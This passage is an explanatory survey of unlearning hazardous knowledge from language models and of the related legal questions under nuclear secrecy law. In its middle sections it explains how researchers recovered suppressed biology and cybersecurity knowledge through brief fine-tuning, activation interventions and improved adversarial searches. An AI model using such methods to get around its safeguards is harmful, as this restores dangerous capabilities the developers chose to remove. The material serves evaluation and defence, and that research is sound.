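where $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. By the time the probability of "1871" has fallen to one in 10,000, the loss on that token is 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so the software can keep improving its own objective long after the model has stopped giving the date, and may ruin the model's general writing in the process. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a variant designed to avoid this collapse. Another method trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability, which at least provides a definite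 place to stop.

### Misdirecting internal activity

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. It came from Li and colleagues, the makers of WMDP. The first version of their paper used a related method, CUT, which pushed the activity in a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge. RMU uses a random direction. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its objective as

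$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\lVert h(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_R}\lVert h(x_R) - h_0(x_R) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the forget loss, where $h(x_F)$ is the activity at one layer while the model reads a passage from the forget set, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push the activity along $u$. The second term is the retain loss, which compares the activity on a retain passage, $h(x_R)$, with the original model's activity on the same passage, $h_0(x_R)$.

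Real activity consists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a page about the sauce produces the activity (3, 1), $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10. The target is then (6, 8), and the forget loss is $3^2 + 7^2 = 58$. If training has moved the activity on a page about lighthouses from (2, 5) to (2.1, 4.9), the retain loss is 0.02. Training therefore mostly changes how the model processes the page about the sauce.

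The later layers receive something close to noise whenever the sauce comes up. Dang and colleagues show mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it writes wrong answers or nonsense. They also found that RMU works poorly in the middle and later layers, where the activity can already be larger than $c$, and proposed a version that adjusts $c$ to the size of that activity.

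Li and colleagues found that adjusting three neighbouring layers was enough. The method therefore needs little computation, but it leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including any weights there that help store the recipe.

### Circuit breaking and simulated tampering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped the random target. Their method, circuit breaking, trains the activity on harmful text to point in a direction unrelated to the original one:

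$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\bigl(0, \cos(h_0(x), h(x))\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activity point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, at which point the software stops pushing them apart. A retain loss much like RMU's protects everything else. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the rerouting term and gradually shifts it until the two terms have equal weight.

Zou and colleagues designed this method to interrupt harmful output, whether or not the underlying knowledge remains. Across a range of attempts to get harmful answers from a version of Llama 3 8B, the method reduced the average success rate from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, with almost no loss on general tests. Other researchers later used the method for unlearning.

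Tampering attack resistance (TAR) prepares a model for people who will retrain it. As *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes it, each round of training first simulates several steps of an attack, then measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, and finally adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less:

$$L_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}\bigl(\text{attack}(\theta)\bigr)\right]$$

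$L_{\text{TR}}$ is the average harm measured after each of a set of practice attacks. The weakness of this approach is that a real attacker may use an attack outside that set. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reports tests against 26 kinds of retraining in biology and 24 each in chemistry and computer security. TAR withstood many of them, but its resistance varied against methods that train only a small number of added weights.

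### The first results on WMDP

In March 2024, Li and colleagues reported that CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, and on its computer security questions from 42.9 to 24.9 percent, which is no better than guessing. The model's MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. Three older methods either left much more of the knowledge in place or damaged the model much more. In a larger model, Yi-34B, CUT lowered the biology score from 76.3 to 30.9 percent and the MMLU score by 3.9 points.

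Unlearning mostly damaged knowledge of the most closely related subjects. Zephyr kept most of its knowledge of college biology but lost a great deal of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues didn't try to make models unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the knowledge was still there. Probes of the model's internal activity did only slightly better than guessing. They then ran an automated search for added text that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours, it had drawn only gibberish from the unlearned model. They concluded that CUT did more than mask the information.

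### Recovering what a model had unlearned

That conclusion lasted about six months. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: one with RMU, one with NPO, and one that they had simply trained to refuse questions on hazardous subjects. They then tried to get the knowledge back without teaching it again. These are the scores on WMDP's biology questions, in percent:

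| Condition | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt at recovery | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After brief training on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After an intervention in internal activity | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

The original model scored 64.4 percent. With the usual correction for guessing, the share of questions it could answer appeared to fall from 53 to 7 percent after RMU, then rose to 49 percent after training on ten examples. Those examples came from a set chosen to exclude the hazardous material, so they probably did not teach the model the answers, and it must have retained them after RMU.

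Łucki and colleagues also explain why the earlier search failed. RMU fills the model's internal activity with noise, which makes a standard search ineffective. Dang and colleagues had considered this effect a strength of RMU because it makes an attacker's calculations harder. But a better-designed search raised the RMU model's score to 53.9 percent. NPO was the most resistant, but it lowered the MMLU score by six points.

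Ten examples of general biology might still overlap slightly with the test questions. Deeb and Roger ruled this out by collecting facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They divided the facts at random into five groups of 157, made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. Learning the year of an election won't bring back the year of a shipwreck if the model has really lost it, but practice at giving some years may restore the rest if unlearning has only taught the model to avoid giving them.

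They measured the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method tested: gradient ascent combined with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. This held for the historical years, for academic subjects and for a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In one experiment, RMU was applied so strongly that the model's accuracy fell to 25 percent on material it was supposed to keep, and most of the years were still recoverable.

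The 88 percent slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because both scores in the ratio include correct guesses. If the original model scored 80 percent and the unlearned one recovered to 70.4, the ratio would be 88 percent, but the unlearned model would have about 83 percent of the original's above-chance accuracy, which is still most of it.

The one exception came when the model was taught invented birthdays after pretraining and then made to unlearn them. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 percent, not far above chance, but RMU's rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that later training makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. Tests that use invented facts, which are popular because researchers can be sure the model hasn't seen them before, may therefore make unlearning look better than it is.

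Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested more methods. They applied eight to Llama 3 8B, saved copies at different stages and subjected the resulting 65 models to 11 kinds of attack. Some attacks changed only the prompt, and others tampered with the weights or internal activity. These are the results for the methods described above, with biology scores in percent and a rating of written conversation out of 10:

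| Method | Biology score | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 points of its apparent unlearning within 16 steps of further training. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the hazardous-knowledge score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted further training, but it left the model barely able to write fluently. O'Brien and colleagues excluded TAR from their comparison because it was expensive and hard to train reliably.

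### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Unlearning can leave knowledge in a model's weights even when the model's output closely matches that of a model that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this with languages. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only one, until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still held much of the language.

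A model that started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model did not have this advantage, and learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. This suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer first suppresses the knowledge by any of the usual methods, then trains a new model, with random weights, to reproduce the suppressed model's probabilities on ordinary text, a process called distillation. The new model learns what the old one's output shows, but not most of the hidden knowledge.

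Distilled models resisted relearning much better than models with unlearning alone, and in some cases nearly as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on the model being distilled. In an experiment that tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the model unlearned with RMU solved 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems. The model unlearned with the method that evens out probabilities solved 80 percent and 1.3 percent respectively, and distilling it produced a better model.

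Training a new model is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights partway:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which erases it. Distillation then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering while using 60 to 80 percent as much computation and labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. The language models had 100 million parameters, and 60 percent of the cost of training a leading model would still be enormous. The method also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

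### Newer methods and comparisons

Researchers have continued to improve on RMU's scores. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues that nobody can interpret RMU's changes, and instead works on features that people can describe. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all of the model's activity equally, and tries to disturb only features tied to the unwanted subject. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU in Llama 3 8B and Yi-34B. But it measured forgetting by accuracy on the questions, and the 2024 experiments showed that this accuracy reveals little about the weights.

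Resistance to tampering has improved much less. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found in May 2026 that simple attacks still work against TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful retraining backfire.

Rathi and Radford compared RMU with their filters by training each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. They describe filtering as ten times more robust. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model with RMU needed 13 times less text to reach that level than the one trained with medical tokens removed, and 3 times less than the one trained with loss masking. RMU looked strongest at first because its model was by far the worst at predicting medical text, but this advantage disappeared almost as soon as the retraining began. RMU also did worse relative to filtering as the models grew.

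The advantage over a filter for whole documents was only 1.5 times. That is hard to reconcile with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, whose document filter outlasted methods applied after training by more than a factor of ten. One group measured prediction of medical text and the other measured answers to biology questions, so the direction of the gap is clear but its size is uncertain.

### Handing the knowledge back

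Even perfect removal might not achieve what a developer wants, because a user can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it "ununlearning". O'Brien and colleagues also saw their filtered models use knowledge supplied this way.

Hiding knowledge has an advantage over removing it when the restricted text is supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking responds to a subject whatever its source, so it can also disrupt an answer based on that text, as it did in the experiment. The drawback is that it does this regardless of who supplied the text. If a sauce recipe were restricted, a food inspector who pasted it in to check for allergens would also get nonsense.

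Other critics worry that a model could reconstruct hazardous knowledge after unlearning. Fazl Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something hazardous, so a developer can't simply list the facts to remove. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued more broadly in 2024 that removing information from a model and preventing certain output are separate aims. A model may write something very like a document even if it retains no trace of it, and it may never reproduce a document it has memorized. On this view, unlearning is presented to lawmakers and developers as a way to control a model's output, but it can at best control the model's weights.

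Safety may not require complete removal. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient, though they doubt anyone can measure this reliably. Reconstruction is also prone to error, because a model that must infer ten missing quantities could get any of them wrong. This argument weakens as models improve.

### What a lower score proves

A model that does worse on WMDP after unlearning may have lost the facts, or only the ability to handle that kind of question, or only the tendency to answer it. It is hard to tell these apart from the score. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to refuse scored lower than either unlearned model, although nobody had tried to remove any knowledge from it. The testers had taken the most probable letter as the answer, which was meant to get around refusals.

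Deeb and Roger made models unlearn facts written as plain sentences, then tested them with multiple-choice questions, so that a model couldn't appear to have forgotten the facts just by getting worse at one format. Gradient ascent looked more effective when they used multiple-choice questions for both steps. A score well below 25 percent, the chance level for four options, would also be suspicious, because a model that must choose an answer can avoid the right one that consistently only if its weights still hold information that identifies it.

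Recovered scores need the same careful interpretation. The search that restored the RMU model's multiple-choice score also made it produce written answers again, but these were often wrong and overconfident. Someone who wanted a usable explanation would have gained less than the rise to 53.9 percent suggests.

Lee and colleagues, who developed Token Inoculation, examined written answers in July 2026. Their 14-billion-parameter model with RMU refused 0.4 percent of WMDP's biology questions, answered 8.4 percent correctly and got 91.2 percent wrong. Unlearning had mostly replaced recall with fabrication, and the user had no warning. Not all the wrong answers were harmless. At least one of three language models acting as judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8 percent of the RMU model's answers, compared with 45.0 percent for the original model and 6.9 percent for Token Inoculation. RMU's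 figure was 38.7 percent on questions whose correct answers were themselves usable. Counting an answer if any judge flags it probably inflates these numbers, but an accuracy score would have counted all of those answers as successes.

Retraining on independent facts is the most informative of these tests. If the model recovers the other facts, the knowledge was still there, but a failure to recover them doesn't prove it was removed. The unlearning method may have hidden each fact in a different way, so that recovering one doesn't help recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which Deeb and Roger note can't easily be divided into parts that don't help a person learn the rest.

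### Where unlearning still helps

Unlearning is most useful to a company that keeps its weights private, as Li and colleagues originally proposed. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised the RMU model's score from 26 to 34 percent, while tampering raised it to 57. Łucki and colleagues found a much more effective prompt, but their search required the model's weights, which customers of a private model don't have. The company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security specialists. It would have to compare unlearning with ordinary refusal training and classifiers, which serve much the same purpose and may do less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

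Some companies let customers train their own copies of a private model. Ten unrelated examples were enough to undo RMU, so a customer with no interest in weapons might undo it by accident. Li and colleagues suggest applying unlearning after the customer's training, before the company deploys the copy.

Unlearning is also faster than filtering, which would require training a new model. Che and colleagues used at most 1,600 short passages from the forget set for each method, or about 800,000 tokens, while pretraining can take trillions. A company could apply unlearning within days and rely on it until its next model, for which it could filter the data properly. Many companies already distil their large models into cheaper ones, and could unlearn the hazardous knowledge first at little extra cost.

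These companies can also use the attacks that defeat unlearning to test their own models. In 64 of Che and colleagues' 65 models, the more effective of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and retraining still recovered at least as much in 60 of the 65. A company can't test every prompt its customers might invent, but it can retrain a copy of its model and use the result as a cautious estimate of what customers could extract with prompts. All 65 models came from Llama 3 8B, so the estimate may be less reliable for other models.

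## Secrecy law, model weights and the charge of censorship

When a company retrains its model and recovers facts it had tried to remove, it learns that the weights still contained them. If those facts concern nuclear weapons, the company may also have a legal problem, because US law restricts some nuclear information no matter who produced it.

### Born secret

Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but nuclear weapons information needs no such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls this information Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the term covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified.

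Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, explains that Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that the restriction applies from the moment the information originates. It applies even if the government doesn't own or control the information, whereas the executive order requires government ownership or control. The Act doesn't forbid people to work out Restricted Data for themselves, but they may not pass it on without authorization.

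Congress adopted such a broad rule partly because it couldn't agree on a narrower one. The first draft of the 1946 Act left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, so the final version restricted nearly everything. Developers have the same difficulty when they try to remove hazardous biology from a model and keep the rest.

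Officials have mostly enforced the rule by asking people to comply. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the government's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium enrichment when officials asked them to. Under rules from 1998, the Department of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data only after the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally makes that decision in writing. The first such decision came in 2001.

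The main offences concern communication. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for passing on the data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Someone without that intent can still be imprisoned for up to ten years if they had "reason to believe" that the data would be used that way.

A stricter section, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, covers current and former government employees, contractors and licensees. They commit an offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorized person and have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data, whatever consequences they expect. Several AI developers hold federal contracts, so this section might apply to them.

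### The student and the magazine

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper with a design for an atomic bomb, based on public sources and his own calculations. He wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who supervised the work, told him to expect no classified information and later gave the paper an A. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Lange describes the uproar that followed as the public finally realizing that no nuclear secrets were left.

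Accounts differ on what became of the paper. Time reported that Phillips's sources were all public but that the paper he compiled from them became a top-secret document. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis of how the Act applies to AI, also write that the government classified it. But according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, the government never seized the paper, and Dyson took it out of circulation himself. Under the Act, the paper could have been Restricted Data without any official marking it classified.

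Three years later, the magazine *The Progressive* commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, and said that all the information came from unclassified sources. The editors asked the department to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the editors decided to publish anyway, the government sued.

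In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the government admitted that some of the information was already public, but argued that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (Warren, 1979). On this argument, a journalist could be barred from publishing a combination of facts even if each one was already available in a library.

Warren accepted this. Morland had needed enough expertise to recognize what was relevant and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. Warren compared him to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large industry and many capable scientists, but that it might help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. He recognized that stopping the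 magazine by mistake would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrote that a mistake in the other direction "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In March 1979 he issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed the same information. The department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. The government gave up after another newspaper published a private citizen's letter that also revealed the secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and Morland's article appeared in November. Quist describes the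 case as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply.

### Answers and weights

Zhang and Henderson argue that a chatbot that combined public facts into instructions for a nuclear weapon would be doing what Morland did, so its output could well be Restricted Data. They think a court would very likely find a violation. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

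A court would first have to decide who communicated the information. With a hosted chatbot, the developer's computers send the answer to the user, so the developer appears to have communicated it. If a user downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer has supplied only the weights, perhaps a year earlier, and may never know what the model wrote.

Zhang and Henderson consider whether the weights of an open model could themselves be born secret. If the public could retrieve nuclear information from the weights, the whole model, or perhaps only the weights that store it, might be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the information. If the developer could prevent the model from revealing the information, perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data. A company can filter a model's answers if it keeps the weights private, but it can do very little once it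 publishes them.

The distinction is sensible, but the reason for it is open to question. Locking a document in a safe doesn't declassify it, so it is hard to see why a filter would change the status of the weights behind it. A better reason may be that the offence is communication, and a company that publishes its weights communicates everything in them, while one that keeps them closed communicates only the answers. The statute covers any information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Unlearning might not help, since retraining can bring much of the information back.

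If weights can be Restricted Data, even a closed model causes legal problems, because engineers without clearance may already be working with it and sending a copy to a cloud provider could count as communication. The developer of an ordinary model also cannot separate out "only the weights that store the information", because nothing links particular weights to particular facts. A developer with a modular design such as GRAM might at least be able to delete the relevant module.

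A developer also has no easy way to find out whether its model contains Restricted Data, since the people who could recognize it may not confirm it. Anthropic solved this by having the NNSA test Claude. Zhang and Henderson argue that such private arrangements might work for a handful of large companies, but that smaller developers need clear thresholds and a known procedure. They want the government to evaluate both open models that might contain nuclear information and systems that could reconstruct it through their own research. The 1998 rule, which requires a personal decision in writing, seems designed for an occasional article or invention and would be hard to apply to a system that can produce thousands of designs a day.

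The Act may also limit what US states can do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable in some cases if their models helped cause mass casualties with CBRN weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Act has no clause preserving state law, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority over the nuclear part of such rules.

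### Risk warnings as evidence

A prosecutor would also have to show what the developer intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own warnings could be used against them, such as Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it believed AI was "substantially closer" to posing real CBRN risks than a year earlier. In their reading, Warren more or less assumed that the editors had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article could do harm. A developer that had publicly predicted the harm would be in an even weaker position.

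The comparison with the editors has limits. Before the lawsuit, officials had told the editors by telephone and in person that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. A company that warns about CBRN risks in general has had no such notice about any particular output. The statute also refers to a belief that the data "will be" used to cause injury, which is stronger than a belief that it might be. Warren was deciding on a preliminary injunction, for which the government needed to show only a reasonable likelihood of success, while a criminal conviction would require much stronger proof.

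Using warnings this way would also give companies a reason to stop publishing them. The public would then know less about the risks, and a company that had never tested its model might be safer in court than one that had tested it carefully.

### An untested rule and a false design

No appeals court has decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of speech. As Zhang and Henderson acknowledge, Warren's decision doesn't bind other courts. He relied on written statements from experts, and said that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite views of the case. He also placed the article in an "extremely narrow" exception to the ban on stopping publication in advance. A court might not extend that exception to a general-purpose model, since most of its output has nothing to do with weapons. It would also have to consider whether the First Amendment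 protects a chatbot's answers at all, which is unsettled.

The question is harder when a model fabricates a detailed, confident and completely wrong weapon design. The Act's definition refers to "all data concerning" design and doesn't say that the data must be true. But Warren's reasoning depended on accuracy. He found that Morland's article was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything published before, and that no public source correctly described the type of design the United States used. It is hard to argue that a useless design would give a foreign nation an advantage, although someone who tried to follow it might still cause an accident. Phillips's paper may have been a borderline case, since Dyson thought the sketch was too rough to tell whether the bomb would explode.

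If the government can restrict a weapon design only when it is accurate, every lawsuit reveals something about the design's accuracy. By suing *The Progressive*, the government drew attention to Morland's article, and Warren's published opinion then confirmed that much of it was right. The government could avoid such confirmations by treating accurate and inaccurate designs alike, much as it declines to comment on a whole subject. But then it would be restricting false statements about nuclear weapons, which Warren's argument about irreparable harm does little to support.

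### Export controls and published information

Export controls cover transfers abroad and, in many cases, sharing with foreign nationals. They generally exempt published information, whereas a nuclear secret stays restricted under the Atomic Energy Act even after it leaks.

Under the exemption for published material, a company might need a licence to send closed weights to one foreign customer but not to publish the same weights for everyone. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 worked this way, controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempting published weights. The exemption made some sense because published weights are practically impossible to control, but it favoured releases that a developer can't reverse. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

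In June 2026 the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, argued against the ban. The interviewer noted that independent researchers had examined an Amazon report on the models and concluded that Amazon had not got them to produce working attack code. The dispute was therefore about what the models could do and did not depend on finding a restricted document in their weights.

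Citing Reuters, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malicious software, and to restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. The proposal cites threats to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and important state systems.

Defining a tool by its function avoids the question of whether weights contain a secret. But general-purpose models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can also find software flaws, and a definition broad enough to include them could cover almost any strong programming model. Moonshot says open weights let more organizations check their software, including old systems that nobody else examines.

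### Song lyrics in the weights

Courts have already had to decide in copyright disputes whether a model's weights contain a text. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to heise, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of songs such as "Atemlos" almost exactly on request. OpenAI argued that its models' parameters only reflected what the models had learned from training data. The court concluded that the model must have memorized the lyrics, and prohibited OpenAI from storing them.

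The court inferred from the model's output that the text was stored in its weights. If a short request produces a long and distinctive text, coincidence is very unlikely, so the text must have come from the prompt or the weights. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. The two courts considered different models and different laws, but both asked whether the work was in the weights. According to heise, a US court ruled for the companies in a case about GitHub's programming assistant. The plaintiffs complained that the assistant had repeated code without naming its source, so the case is a weaker guide to what weights contain.

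The German reasoning would work for a memorized page of a restricted report if the court could see the original, but it would work badly for a single figure, which a model might have guessed. Copyright also protects an author's expression, so a model may state the facts in a book in its own words, whereas the Atomic Energy Act restricts the facts themselves, however anyone phrases them.

Origin matters in copyright law, so a songwriter who independently writes an existing tune has not copied it. Under the born-secret rule, someone who independently works out Restricted Data is still not free to publish it. A developer accused of reproducing lyrics can therefore argue that its model never stored them, but showing that a model had reconstructed a nuclear design rather than recalled it would not be a defence.

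### Filters as tools of censorship

A government or company that can remove weapons knowledge from a model can use the same methods to remove political knowledge. *Position* gives evidence from China, where companies reportedly use keyword lists to filter "problematic" content out of training data. The internet regulator reportedly also requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chatbots from DeepSeek and Baidu refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

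Filtering takes far more computing power and expertise than changing a chatbot's instructions, but it is harder for users to detect. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user knows that something is being withheld. A filtered model may answer fluently but wrongly, as some of Rathi and Radford's models did on medicine, and a student who asked it about a suppressed protest might get an invented account. Censorship can also spread through training data. *Position* cites studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese, probably because Chinese government controls had shaped the text they were trained on.

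Democracies can suppress useful information as well. In 1980 the human rights advocate Aryeh Neier warned that officials could use the born-secret rule to stop reporting on nuclear accidents and contamination. Filtering nuclear weapons material out of a model might likewise remove histories of weapons tests and the medical records of people who lived near the test sites. Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the hydrogen bomb to debate secrecy. His argument is fair for a weapon design but much weaker for an accident report.

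Removing too much would also hurt biologists and doctors, since both filters and refusal training catch some ordinary virology. Vaccine researchers and outbreak investigators need many of the same facts as an attacker. Nobody seems to have measured how much losing this information slows research, so it is hard to weigh the slowdown against the harm that filters might prevent.

Early nuclear research shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of secrecy. Quist describes how American scientists voluntarily withheld an important measurement in 1940. German scientists had got the same measurement wrong, and the mistake sent their reactor research in a less successful direction for the rest of the war. If the Americans had published, the Germans might have noticed the error. But Leo Szilard, who had led the campaign for secrecy, told the US Senate in 1945 that rules preventing scientists from sharing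 information within the American project had seriously delayed it.

*Position* recommends that developers disclose their methods to independent auditors, that researchers build standard tests for suppressed information, and that governments prevent a few companies from dominating the market. It doesn't call for an end to alignment research. It also considers the objection that its warning is exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, and courts in liberal democracies can stop many abuses. The problem remains despite both points, because a ban doesn't control what domestic models write, and in the United States the First Amendment may partly protect a company that manipulates its own model.

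Developers could also make filters easier to check by naming the subjects they remove and letting outsiders test what else the model has lost, without releasing the rejected documents. They could offer the full model to approved laboratories, as Roland and colleagues propose with GRAM. Such access would help an established vaccine institute more than an independent historian, and it would not help a dissident whose government decides who gets approval.

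### Controlling materials and actions

Zhang and Henderson end by questioning whether information controls are the right tool. They suggest that if an average person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps. Phillips made a similar argument in 1976 when he called for stronger safeguards on plutonium. A bomb design is of little use without the material, which, unlike an idea, inspectors can count and guard.

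US nuclear policy has already moved in this direction once. The 1946 Act was based on the assumption that helping other countries build reactors would help them build weapons. The 1954 Act allowed such help and relied on safeguards to keep the material out of weapons programmes. Quist reports that some of the information declassified in those years helped the spread of nuclear weapons more than expected, and India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy power to control certain unclassified nuclear information.

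Material controls work best where an attacker needs something scarce. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check orders and customers' identities, although many other supplies are ordinary laboratory goods. Hacking requires little more than a computer and a network connection, so there is almost no material to control. Governments can prosecute intruders and limit access to the strongest models, but much of the protection has to come from fixing software before someone attacks it, which takes the same knowledge a filter would remove.
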